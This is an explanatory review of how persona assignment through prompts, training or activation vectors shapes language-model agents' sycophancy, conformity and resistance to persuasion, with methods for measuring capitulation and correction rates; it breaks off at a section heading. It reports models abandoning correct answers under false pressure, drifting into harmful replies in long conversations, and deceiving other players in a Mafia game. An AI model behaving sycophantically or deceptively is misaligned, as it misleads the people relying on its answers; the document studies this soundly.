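# Persona and role assignment in training language-model agents: effects on behaviour and on resistance to persuasion

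## What a persona is and how a language-model agent is given one

A persona is the character a language model presents to people and other programs, consisting of a name, a role, personality traits and a style of speaking. Developers write personas for customer-service bots, tutors, clinical advisers, game characters and participants in simulated debates. Some developers only describe the character in the model's instructions, while others train the model further until it adopts the character without them. Both methods change how the model words its answers, and may also change how easily a user or another model can persuade it to abandon or adopt a correct answer.

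A language model by itself receives a prompt and returns text. An agent is a model that acts over several steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides an agent into the model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness and scaffold are software around the model that connects it to tools and can hold an action for human approval. They let the model plan, act and adapt its plan to the outcome. A model that argues with a user over ten messages, or debates with other models, also acts over several steps. Each step can bring in outside text, such as a search result, a colleague's objection or another agent's verdict, which may lead the agent to change its answer.

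### Why one model can produce many characters

In pre-training, developers train a model to predict the next words in an enormous collection of documents. To predict how a quarrel on a web forum continues, a model needs some representation of who is quarrelling, what they believe and how they write. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a pre-trained model to an author who can write many characters. In post-training, developers reinforce helpful and accurate answers, which refines one of these characters, which the paper calls the Assistant. This is the default persona, the one a model shows when nobody requests another.

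On this view, the Assistant differs from the model as a character in a novel differs from the novelist. It makes sense to ask whether the Assistant is stubborn, even though the same question about the underlying network may have no good answer. Marks and colleagues offer the idea as a useful mental model but leave open how much it explains, since some of an assistant's behaviour could come from outside any persona.

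Measurements of models' internal activity support part of this. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost. They asked each role 240 questions under each of five instructions, for 1,200 answers per role, and averaged the model's internal activity over the answers that stayed in character. The roles differed most along a dimension running from theatrical figures, such as bards and tricksters, to evaluators and consultants. The default persona was almost at the consultants' end. Gemma, the only one of the three models with a public pre-trained version, showed nearly the same dimensions before post-training. That comparison is a little weaker because the researchers fed the pre-trained version answers written by the finished model.

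They also found that post-training ties a model only loosely to its default persona. In long conversations with an emotionally distressed user, for example, the model's internal activity moved away from the Assistant's region and its answers became harmful. Written instructions can also move a model away from its default. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) points out that a trait may score low under the default instructions and high when the instructions ask for it. Anyone measuring the effect of a new persona has to compare it with the default.

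### The four parts of a persona

A hospital might, for example, set up an agent named Maren Holt to check prescriptions. Its role is medication reviewer, so it compares each prescription with the patient's record and warns the doctor of dangerous doses. Its personality traits are high conscientiousness and low agreeableness, so it checks every dose and does not withdraw a warning to avoid conflict. Its style is brief and formal.

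A developer can change an agent's name, role, traits or tone without changing the others. The developer could rename the agent Dr Holt or Sam, or give it the role of a critic who looks for faults in another agent's review. The agent could also keep its name, role and traits but take a warmer tone, replacing "Dose too high for this patient's renal function" with "Thanks for sending this over! I'm a bit worried about the dose, because her kidneys may not clear it", which makes the same claim.

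Traits and style are the hardest parts of a persona to keep separate. Style affects only wording, while a trait should affect what the agent does, such as whether Maren withdraws a correct warning when the doctor is annoyed. An instruction to "be friendly" can easily change both. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* compares versions of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained towards different personalities, by asking each where to buy steroids. The sarcastic, caring and casual versions all refuse in their own styles, but the sarcastic one also points to legal supplements, which the original model's refusal did not, so the content changed slightly along with the tone.

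*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's texts, such as traits, values and style. Behaviour can still vary with the situation, and the paper gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually with friends. Such a person responds consistently to each kind of situation, so a tester can learn little about a persona from one polite answer.

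Researchers classify personas in different ways. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 studies of debate among agents, separates role from persona and divides persona into background, personality and stance, meaning a position that the agent must defend. Studies of persuasion need to account for stance, since an agent that holds firm because it was told to defend a claim is following instructions, which reveals nothing about its character. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates the model's persona from the user's, which a system uses to tailor its answers. Only the model's persona is relevant here.

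For traits, most of the vocabulary comes from the Big Five, a set of five dimensions that psychologists use to describe human personality. Each is a scale, and a person or a persona can fall anywhere along it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists these labels for the two ends:

| Dimension | High end | Low end |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | inventive | consistent |
| Conscientiousness | dependable | careless |
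| Extraversion | outgoing | solitary |
| Agreeableness | compassionate | self-interested |
| Neuroticism | nervous | calm |

A model's position on one of these scales summarises a pattern in its output. It does not imply that the model has the feelings a person with that trait would have.

### Ways of imposing a persona

The easiest way to give a model a persona is a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation, such as "You are Maren Holt, a medication reviewer. You are meticulous and blunt." The prompt changes the text the model reads but not the model itself, so a new conversation without those instructions begins with the default persona. Tseng and colleagues found in 2024 that prompting was the predominant way to make models play roles, and Motger and colleagues describe the same practice in debate research. Much of the evidence on personas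 therefore concerns models that were given a description of a character but not trained to play it.

The other common way to give a model a persona is to change its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. A persona trained into the weights is present in every user's conversations until someone trains the model again. Developers have three main methods for doing this and often combine them.

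In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. The hospital would collect or generate a few thousand conversations in which Maren reviews prescriptions, and training would adjust the model's weights to make answers like hers more likely.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same message, one marked as better. The better answer might keep a justified warning after the doctor complains, while the other drops it. Training adjusts the weights to make the better answer more likely and the other less likely, so the developer can explicitly teach a difference that a single example would only imply.

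In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. A person, another model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The result depends heavily on the scorer. If doctors scored the answers and preferred a reviewer who agreed with them, Maren would learn to agree.

Lambert calls this kind of work character training when it targets personality, values or manner, and notes that it needs no new algorithms. In an interview that Lambert quotes, Amanda Askell of Anthropic says that the company's researchers write down the traits, and the model then writes user messages relevant to them, answers those messages and ranks its answers by how well they fit the traits. Open Character Training, a public project that Lambert co-authored in 2025, combined preference pairs with supervised fine-tuning on text in which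 the model reflects on its own character.

A further method changes neither the instructions nor the weights. While a model writes, each layer of the network holds a long list of numbers, its internal activity. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns in this activity that control character traits. To find one, researchers have the model answer questions under instructions that bring a trait out and again under instructions that suppress it. They average the activity in each set of answers and subtract:

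$v = \bar{a}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{a}_{\text{no trait}}$

The difference $v$ is the persona vector. At each step of generating text, the software replaces the activity $h$ at a chosen layer with $h + \alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Vectors for several traits can be added together, and Lambert reports that Feng and colleagues did this with ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five scale. The effect stops when the operator stops adding the vector. Most people who rent a model through a company's service can't use this method because it requires access to the model's internals.

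Lambert ranks three ways to give a model a persona, from least to most effect and effort: prompting, adding vectors and training. He says prompting gets "shockingly far" but is not stable.

### Persuasion, sycophancy and conformity

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines persuasion as an intentional effort to influence another party's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication. This includes rational persuasion, which openly offers arguments and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits the other party's reasoning, for example by deception. The doctor uses rational persuasion when they show Maren a new blood test with normal kidney function, and Maren withdraws the warning.

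Sycophancy is agreement with a user, or flattery, at the expense of accuracy. For example, the doctor says "I've prescribed this for twenty years, it's fine", and Maren withdraws a correct warning. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) requires three conditions. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or an objection; the answer shifts towards it; and the shift damages the answer's factual grounding, its scrutiny of assumptions or some similar quality. Under this definition, neither warmth alone nor a change of mind on new evidence is sycophancy. Applying the third condition takes judgement, and the evidence for the proposal so far comes from a pilot with 48 items.

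Conformity means adopting the stance of other agents. For example, a reviewing agent called Maren correctly answers that a dose is unsafe, then changes her answer after three other reviewing agents report that it is safe.

These definitions identify the source of the pressure but not why a model gave way, and experiments on that question have produced conflicting evidence. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, tested 15 models against a single authoritative user and against a unanimous group of three agents. Models that yielded more to the user tended to yield more to the group, and Zhang and Chen argue that a shared mechanism is responsible. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, removed the speaker. They asked six small open models a question, inserted six unattributed lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. The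 models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. Attributing the wrong answer to a panel of experts raised the share to 79.4%. Most of the changes in answer therefore needed no social pressure. Some of the correlation that Zhang and Chen found could also come from the models' exposure to a wrong answer, which both the user and the group supplied.

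Uncertainty is another cause of yielding to a user, which Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) call "conformity" in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*. They sampled each model's answer to a question 50 or 100 times before a user suggested a different one. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched in 7.0% of cases when all its samples had agreed and in 77.2% when they had not. So a persona that appears to make an agent easier to persuade may only have made it less sure of its answers.

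### When an agent should yield

An agent that never changes its mind is as faulty as one that always does. If Maren keeps her warning after seeing the new blood test, a patient may go without a drug she needs. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that models deferred more to specialists than to junior clinicians and could not reliably tell valid opinions from fabricated ones. It likewise concludes that making the models harder to persuade would also stop them from accepting corrections.

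*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) supplies a workable standard for judging resistance to persuasion. A model should keep a correct answer when the user objects without new information, and should replace a wrong answer when it receives relevant evidence. In one example, a model correctly calls Brendan Canty a musician, but changes its answer to poet when the user says, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" In another, a model attributes a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then reads a reference note and correctly changes its answer to Max Bruch. The capitulation rate is the share of correct answers that a model abandons under false pressure, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects on good grounds.

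A model that rarely gives in to false assertions can also be poor at accepting corrections. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false assertions least often and accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 gave in about as rarely but accepted considerably more corrections. Counting all changed answers together would have hidden this difference.

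The standard is easiest to apply when a question has a known answer and the evidence comes as a document. A specialist's bare opinion is harder to classify because it contains no argument, yet a sensible reviewer would give it more weight than a stranger's. Ma and colleagues found that their models corrected fewer errors when the same reference note was presented as the user's own claim. This suggests that models already discount evidence according to its source, but nobody has shown whether they do so by the right amount.

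A persona makes an agent better at resisting persuasion only if the agent abandons fewer correct answers and still accepts as many sound corrections as it would without the persona. Testing this means comparing both rates with those of the same model without the persona or, if training produced the persona, with those of a model trained on the same conversations with the persona removed.

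## Measuring how easily an agent is persuaded

To measure a persona's effect, a developer first tests the original model, before any persona training. This baseline also shows whether the questions leave room for a change. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found that one small open model, Qwen3-4B, abandoned none of its correct answers in two versions of a multiple-choice test. No persona could have improved that result, so detecting an improvement would require harder questions or stronger arguments. Choosing the questions before training also keeps the developer from later picking ones that favour the persona. If training has several stages, the developer can repeat the test after each, as *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does when measuring how often models change right answers to wrong ones.

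### The procedure

The hospital in the earlier example might want to know whether training a model to be Maren Holt, its medication reviewer, makes the model easier to talk out of a correct warning. The tester needs questions with known answers. They can't know in advance which questions a model will get right, so each one needs a false argument for a wrong answer and a sound argument for the right answer. The test has four steps.

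1. Ask the question in a new conversation and record the answer.
2. If the answer is right, present the false argument; if it is wrong, present the sound one. Spread the argument over several messages. A doctor arguing falsely might first object, then mention twenty years of practice, then cite a study that does not exist.
3. Ask the question again.
4. Hold several exchanges about something else, then ask once more.

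One attempt per question is too few. A model that gives way in 20% of attempts will hold firm in most of them, so a tester who takes only its most likely reply will record no capitulation. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 replies per question, using a setting that lets replies vary, and recorded the share in which the model gave way.

How easily a model is persuaded depends heavily on how the objection is worded. Gupta and colleagues examined the SycEval test, in which some objections name a wrong answer and others only ask whether the model is sure. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar split in commercial models, which they tested without personas on short moral dilemmas. When the user asserted the opposite verdict, GPT-5-mini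 changed its own 38.1 points more often than it did with no pushback, but a mild challenge that asserted nothing added only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opposite verdict added 13.1 points and the mild challenge added 21.7. Which models yielded most to one kind of pressure barely predicted which yielded most to the other. A persona could also make an agent more resistant to "I think it's B" and less resistant to "are you sure?", so the test should include both.

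Asking the question again can affect the rest of the conversation, because an agent that has just restated its answer may go on to defend it. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by copying the dialogue after each turn and asking the question only in the copy. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) does the same but records the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" instead of a written reply. The finer scale added little there, since more than four in five readings were close to one extreme.

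Some answers change without any argument, as they did when Hu and Qu only asked models to double-check. Huang and Zhang handle this with a matched control: they delete the user's objection, keep every other character of the conversation, and ask again. The effect of the objection is then

$\Delta = p_{\text{changed, with objection}} - p_{\text{changed, without objection}}$

In one condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 26% of its answers even when no one objected to them. Without this no-objection control, a tester would have attributed those reversals to persuasion.

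### Capitulation rate and correction rate

Written as formulas, the two rates are:

$\text{capitulation rate} = \dfrac{\text{right answers abandoned after a false argument}}{\text{right first answers}}$

$\text{correction rate} = \dfrac{\text{wrong answers put right after a sound argument}}{\text{wrong first answers}}$

An agent that never changes its answer can score a perfect 0% on how often misleading arguments talk it out of a correct answer, and one that always gives in can score a perfect 100% on how often valid arguments lead it to correct a wrong one. The DuET-PD test and a method called Persuasion-Balanced Training therefore use both kinds of argument. When the pressure comes from other agents, testers often report a conformity rate instead, which measures how often an agent adopts the others' stance, whether or not that stance is correct.

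The following numbers are invented. A tester puts 200 medication questions to the original model and to the same model after persona training.

| | Original model | Persona model |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers | 160 | 156 |
| Abandoned after a false argument | 40 | 62 |
| Capitulation rate | 25.0% | 39.7% |
| Wrong first answers | 40 | 44 |
| Put right after a sound argument | 24 | 34 |
| Correction rate | 60.0% | 77.3% |
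| Correction rate minus capitulation rate | 35.0 points | 37.5 points |

The persona model gives in more often to false arguments and to sound ones, so its capitulation rate and its correction rate are both higher. The gap between the two rates, a rough measure of how well the model tells sound arguments from false ones, has barely moved. Training seems to have made the model more likely to change its answer without changing its judgement of arguments. Both rates are needed to see this, because the capitulation rate alone would suggest that the persona had made the model gullible, and the correction rate alone would suggest that it had made the model more open to evidence.

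The persona model still loses more right answers than the original model. After all these arguments, it falls from 156 right answers to 128, while the original falls from 160 to 144. Both began with far more right answers than wrong ones, so a general readiness to change answers loses more right answers than it gains. The same readiness could be an advantage in a hospital where doctors' corrections are nearly always sound. The tester therefore needs some idea of how often real users are wrong.

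With samples of this size, chance could account for part of the difference. The usual approximate 95% interval for a difference between two rates is

$(p_2 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\dfrac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the capitulation rates, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of correct first answers. The difference is 14.7 points, with an interval of about 5 to 25. The persona probably raised capitulation, but the increase could be slight or very large. The correction rates are based on only 40 and 44 questions, and the interval for their difference runs from about −2 to 37 points, so that increase could be due to chance. The small change in the gap is even more uncertain, with an interval of roughly −20 to 25 points. To claim that a persona did not change the gap, a tester needs many more questions that the models get wrong.

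#### Comparing the same questions

The original model got 160 questions right and the persona model got 156, but the two sets of questions differ. If only one model got a question right, it was probably close to guessing, and Guo and colleagues found that models are easily persuaded to change answers they are uncertain about. Huang and Zhang sampled each model's verdict on a dilemma 21 times without pressure. A mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when at least four of the 21 verdicts differed from the majority than when all of them agreed.

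Comparing only the questions that both models answered correctly removes much of this problem. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that there are 146 such questions, and that the original model abandons its correct answer on 30 of them and the persona model on 54. The rates are now 20.5% and 37.0%, and the difference grows from 14.7 to 16.4 points. The tester can also compare the models question by question. Suppose both models abandon their answers on 18 questions, the original model alone on 12 and the persona model alone on 36. McNemar's test gives the probability that chance would split those last 48 questions at least this unevenly, which is about one in a thousand. The interval for the difference also narrows, to about 8 to 25 points.

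The choice of questions can change the size of the measured effect. When Gupta and colleagues moved a formatting instruction from the objection into the question, Qwen2.5-3B's capitulation rate rose by 14.3 points on the 42 questions it got right. On the 36 of those that Qwen3-4B also got right, the rate rose by 19.0 points.

Using only the shared questions leaves out every question that the persona made the model get wrong before anyone argued with it, so a tester should still report the fall from 160 right answers to 156.

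### Whether the change lasts and affects later work

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) designed a test to distinguish a lasting change in an agent's stance from echoing a user's view for a message or two. They asked an agent to choose between two opposing claims on a controversial topic, such as university tenure, and then gave it a one-sentence argument for the side it had rejected. The agent had to state whether it agreed, put the stance in its own words and name a consideration it would apply in future. The researchers then asked for its choice again, and a third time after eight unrelated question-and-answer exchanges. They gave each agent one of six personas through a one-sentence prompt, without any training. Because the topics have no correct answer, the test measures changes of stance rather than capitulation.

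Testing over eight exchanges made a clear difference to the results for GPT-4.1-nano. After appeals to authority, 69.4% of its stances changed and stayed changed, 20.9% changed and then reverted, and 9.7% never changed. A tester who stopped at the second question would have counted about 90% as persuaded. Llama 3.1 8B's stances almost never reverted.

Many stances also changed when the researchers used no persuasive tactic. For GPT-4.1-nano, 51.5% changed and stayed changed. For Llama the figure was 86.7%, higher than under any of the five tactics. Being asked to commit to a stance may have moved the agents more than the arguments did. Whatever the cause, only the difference from the no-tactic rate, not the raw rate, indicates how persuadable these models are.

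The personas seemed to affect the results, although they were similar. On Mistral Nemo 12B with no persuasion tactic, the rate of lasting changes ranged from 14.3% for an agent told to be "neutral, concise, and practical" to 46.4% for one told to be straightforward, efficient and focused on completing tasks. The true difference is probably smaller, because these are the lowest and highest of six rates and each comes from few trials. The published percentages move in steps of about 3.6 points, which suggests about 28 trials per persona.

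Jeong and colleagues then asked whether persuading an agent on one topic changes its work on another, an effect they call persuasion propagation. GPT-4.1-nano agents wrote code or researched a subject on the web after a persuasive conversation, a neutral conversation with a matching structure, or no conversation.

| Average per run | No conversation | Neutral | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research time (seconds) | 83.1 | 61.5 | 95.9 |
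| Web domains visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Coding time (seconds) | 21.4 | 51.0 | 25.2 |

Persuaded agents spent 56% longer on web research and half as long on coding as agents given the neutral conversation. Jeong and colleagues attribute these differences to persuasion rather than to context in general. That is hard to accept in full, because on all three measures the persuaded agents behaved more like agents with no earlier conversation than the neutral group did, so much of the difference could come from something in the neutral conversation. Agents that resisted the argument also spent about as long on web research (97.9 seconds) as agents that accepted it (94.8 seconds). Combinations of persona and tactic that produced more lasting changes of stance did not reliably produce larger changes in behaviour.

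The earlier conversation clearly affected later work, but there is little evidence that adopting the new view caused the effect. The experiment covered only five tasks of each kind. When testing a persona, questions about the agent's stance cannot replace a test of its actual work. An agent like Maren should review some prescriptions after the argument, and the tester should check which records she opens as well as her verdicts.

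Writing a belief directly into the instructions also affected agents' behaviour. Agents told that they believed a claim unrelated to their task made 3.2 web searches on average, compared with 4.4 for agents told that they disbelieved it. The instructions included acting consistently with the belief or disbelief, so the difference is partly obedience. Still, a developer who gives a persona strong opinions may change how it does unrelated tasks.

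### Pressure that builds over a conversation

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants in conversations of five user messages and five replies, since real users rarely stop at one sentence. Another model plays the user, with a background, a goal and a plan for pressing it, and reacts to what the assistant says. Of the 500 scenarios, 390 test for sycophancy. The other 110 test "calibrated validation", which means acknowledging what the user has shared without exaggerating it or taking over the user's decisions. A judge model scores the two separately, so an assistant can be kind to an upset user without being marked as sycophantic.

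Eight current models failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy scenarios under an ordinary assistant prompt. For each failure, the judge quoted the sentence that showed it best. Only 6% of these sentences came from the first reply, and the share rose with each reply, reaching 31% in the fifth. Failures began somewhat earlier than these figures suggest, because the clearest example is not always the first, but a test that ended after one reply would still have missed most of them.

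Pulipaka and colleagues also ran all eight models with a prompt that put accuracy first, and four of them with a prompt they had tuned to do well on both scores. The table gives failure rates for two of the models.

| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: validation | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
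| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Tuned for both | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.0% |

The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models but also made them colder, although on the 110 validation scenarios the increase in coldness was statistically clear for only five. The colder replies kept to the facts but ignored or dismissed what the user had disclosed, which a test that scored only sycophancy would have missed.

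This is evidence about prompted personas, although Pulipaka and colleagues do not present it that way. Their ordinary prompt describes a warm, witty "AI friend", while the accuracy prompt asks for a neutral, economical tone and firmness under pressure. The comparison changes both the assistant's style and its standards of evidence, so it doesn't show which had more effect. The tuned prompt restored the warmth and kept most of the firmness, so an assistant can have both, at least on this test. The tuned prompt may do less well elsewhere, because its writers had access to the scoring rules.

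The test also cannot show whether a persona makes an agent stubborn. One of its rules requires the assistant to change its view when the user supplies good evidence, but no model broke that rule in any of the 16 runs under the first two prompts. A developer who uses the test therefore has to measure the correction rate separately.

### Linear probes

Everything so far depends on what the agent writes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activity instead. For a yes-or-no question such as whether someone has been persuaded, it computes

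$P(\text{persuaded}) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$

where $h$ is that activity at one layer, and training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The language model itself does not change. Applying the probe after every turn gives a curve that may show when persuasion happened, at almost no extra cost.

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained such probes on the activity of Llama 3.2 3B as it processed conversations generated by GPT-4o, using about 100 examples of each outcome. They then applied the probes to dialogues in which one person asks another to donate to charity. In a conversation that ended in refusal, the probe's estimated probability of persuasion fell sharply when the person said no. Across the human dialogues, the probe was most accurate around the middle, when people usually made up their minds. In dialogues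 between models, it was most accurate in the last turn or two, when the decision came.

In the refused conversation, the probability wrongly climbed again when the speakers wished each other a nice day, so the probe had partly learned to detect friendliness. A related probe for agreeableness gave a lower reading when someone asked a clarifying question. Both errors would be serious in a study of personas, because a warm agent that keeps its answer could look persuaded and a meticulous agent that asks questions could look hostile.

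A larger limitation is that the probe detected persuasion between other parties in conversations Llama read, not changes in Llama's own answers. To study Maren, a developer would have to record her internal activity during her arguments with doctors, label each conversation by whether she changed her answer, and test the probe on topics and tones absent from its training.

Other probes separate true statements from false ones, and could in principle show whether an agent that concedes a point still represents its old answer as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used them on prompted and trained personas. The models' answers followed the persona, but their internal representation of the facts mostly stayed the same. Character training began to shift that representation too, most clearly in the larger model. Because training alters the activity that a probe relies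 on, the researchers fitted a new probe to each trained model but used the original model's probe for prompted personas. Some of the difference between the two kinds of persona could therefore come from the probes.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. The researchers trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers, then tracked its scores while the model processed a conversation about its own consciousness. By the end, the scores for questions on that subject had inverted, so answers that first counted as factual now counted as non-factual. This happened even though they had trained the probe to work even when the model was told to answer everything with its opposite, and it also happened when they replayed a script that Gemma had not written.

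An inverted score might mean that the conversation persuaded the model, that the model was continuing a role, or that the probe no longer tracked truth on that topic. Testing the probe on unrelated facts would not show which explanation is right, because Gemma's scores for general science questions stayed roughly stable throughout. For now, probes are not a replacement for the two rates and are best used to find the turn at which something changed, so that a person can read what happened there.

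### Controls

A difference between the persona model and the original can have causes other than the persona. Five controls deal with the most likely ones.

| Control | What the tester runs | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same-data control | A model trained on the same conversations with the persona removed | Any further training would have had this effect |
| Neutral persona | A plain character, described at similar length | Any character description would have had this effect |
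| Reworded persona | Several descriptions of the same character | One phrase caused the effect |
| Repeated runs | The same test several times | Chance |
| Check on the judge | Human labels and a second judge model | The grader made errors |

The same-data control applies only to trained personas. To build one for Maren, the developer would rewrite her training conversations to remove her manner but keep each verdict and reason. This is hard because her refusal to withdraw a warning is part of both her character and the content. Researchers disagree about how much of the apparent effect of a warm style remains with such a control.

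A tester should compare an agent's assigned persona with both a neutral persona and no persona. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, a neutral conversation shortened web research by about 22 seconds compared with no conversation. A bland character description could also change an agent's behaviour, and a tester who used it as the only baseline would then misjudge the assigned persona's effect.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the effect of rewording on 100 of their validation scenarios. Grok 4.6 failed 28% of them under the ordinary prompt, 50% under a three-sentence accuracy prompt, and 28% under a longer accuracy prompt that allowed some warmth. Two prompts with the same purpose led to opposite conclusions about whether asking for accuracy makes Grok cold. Gemini 3.8 Flash became much colder under both, which is better evidence of a real effect. Persuasion tests also need to reword the arguments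 and keep any formatting instruction in the same position. Moving that instruction raised capitulation in Qwen2.5-3B but lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B on the same questions.

A single transcript is weak evidence, because the same scenario can produce a different result when run again. Pulipaka and colleagues ran 100 sycophancy scenarios three times on each of three models. The overall failure rates moved by 3 to 5 points, but only 49% to 62% of the scenarios, depending on the model, received the same verdict all three times. Developers who train a persona into a model should also repeat the training from a different random start, since retesting one trained model cannot show whether another training run would produce the same behaviour.

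Automated judges can distort measurements of how easily an agent is persuaded. Pulipaka and colleagues took one model's answers to 400 SycEval questions, before and after an objection, and had two judge models mark them for correctness. With GPT-4o as the judge, 93 answers appeared to change between right and wrong, compared with 40 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the two judges agreed on only 29. The researchers read 20 of Gemini's 40 cases and found that in 11 the model had kept its correct answer and changed only the phrasing.

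Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem, because a program can compare the answer letters. For written answers, people should label a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. Gupta and colleagues had four people label 48 replies and found that their judge agreed with the majority about as well as the people agreed with one another. When agents are given personas, the sample should include replies in each style, to show whether the judge mistakes polite refusals for concessions or curt concessions for refusals.

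## Choosing a name

A developer can rename an agent by editing one line of its instructions, and the new name can affect persuasion in two ways. First, a model continues a text in a way that fits what came before, so an agent told "You are Maren Holt" may answer slightly differently from one told "You are Bob", and could be easier or harder to persuade. Second, other agents may see the name as a label on each message and trust the message more or less because of it, which could change how readily they accept Maren's warnings.

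### The name in the agent's own instructions

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, when it speaks as a character. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea or habit. The model answered as the default assistant or as one of four prompted characters, or it wrote a story. The characters were Jamy, a janitor in a CD shop; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and Poppy, a dog. Most of the 42,500 short outputs responded to a user expressing an emotion. The researchers kept the features that distinguished these settings, then strengthened or suppressed each one to see how the text changed.

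The four characters retained much of the assistant. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of answers from the assistant and from every character. Another, which makes a speaker describe itself as artificial or as a language model, was active in 47% to 98.9% of answers, depending on the character. The characters differed mostly in later layers, in features for a tone (childlike for Poppy) or a subject (teaching for Jane). Two more features seemed to switch the model from talking about a character to speaking as one. One was active in 7.7% of the assistant's answers and in more than 90% of each character's. When the researchers suppressed both, the model sounded like an assistant trying to play a part.

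Characters in the stories had almost none of the assistant's features. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because someone asking for a story isn't an upset user who needs comfort. The main findings also held in Llama 3.1 8B.

A developer who prompts a model to be Maren can therefore expect much of the default persona to remain. This may include its readiness to agree with users, although Danilov and colleagues did not test persuasion. Their experiment also can't isolate the effect of a name, because each character came with a job or a species. Jane was the character most like the assistant in tone and subject, but probably more because of her teaching job than her name.

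A label in the prompt can change how a model describes itself. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked four open models which model family they belonged to (a developer's line of related models, such as Gemma or Qwen). Without a label, the models named their own family in 35% of answers. When the prompt gave them a false label, they repeated it in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%. This check did not test whether a different self-description makes a model harder to persuade.

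### The name that other agents see

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) measured the effect of personal names in Mini-Mafia, a simplified version of the party game Mafia. Four players called Alice, Bob, Charlie and Diana receive secret roles at random. At night the mafioso kills one of the two villagers, and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote on whom to arrest. The surviving villager has no private information, so the result usually depends on whether the detective or the mafioso is more convincing. Ten models played 14,000 games in various combinations.

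| Name | Share of games won, all roles |
|---|---|
| Bob | 55.96% |
| Alice | 55.55% |
| Charlie | 54.16% |
| Diana | 53.76% |

The shares average more than half because two of the three survivors are on the town's side, which won about 65% of games. Bob's lead over Diana is 2.20 points, with a standard error of 0.68. This lead is unlikely to be due to chance, even though Bob and Diana are the highest and lowest of the four names.

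Costa and Vicente describe the name bias as a shift in trust. In their model of the game, the mafioso's chance of winning, $p$, follows

$\ln\dfrac{p}{1-p} = v(m-d) + \beta_n$

where $m$ is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, $d$ is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and $v$ is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. The last term, $\beta_n$, depends only on the mafioso's name and is positive for a name that the other players trust. As an illustration, a $\beta_n$ of 0.1 would raise the mafioso's average win rate from 35.4% to 37.7%. The formula has no matching term for the detective's name, although a trusted name should help the detective too.

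Speaking order and the choice of model mattered far more than the name. Detectives won 7.10 percentage points more often when they spoke last. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini was right in 85.7% of games, while Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 50.6%, about what random voting would achieve. The effect of the name may depend on the prompt. When Costa and Vicente cut their instructions from about 800 words to 12, the models' deception scores correlated only moderately with the original ones (about 0.5). Each player also read its own name, so "Bob" might have won more often because it argued slightly better, not because others trusted the name.

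#### Labels for an agent's own answer and a peer's
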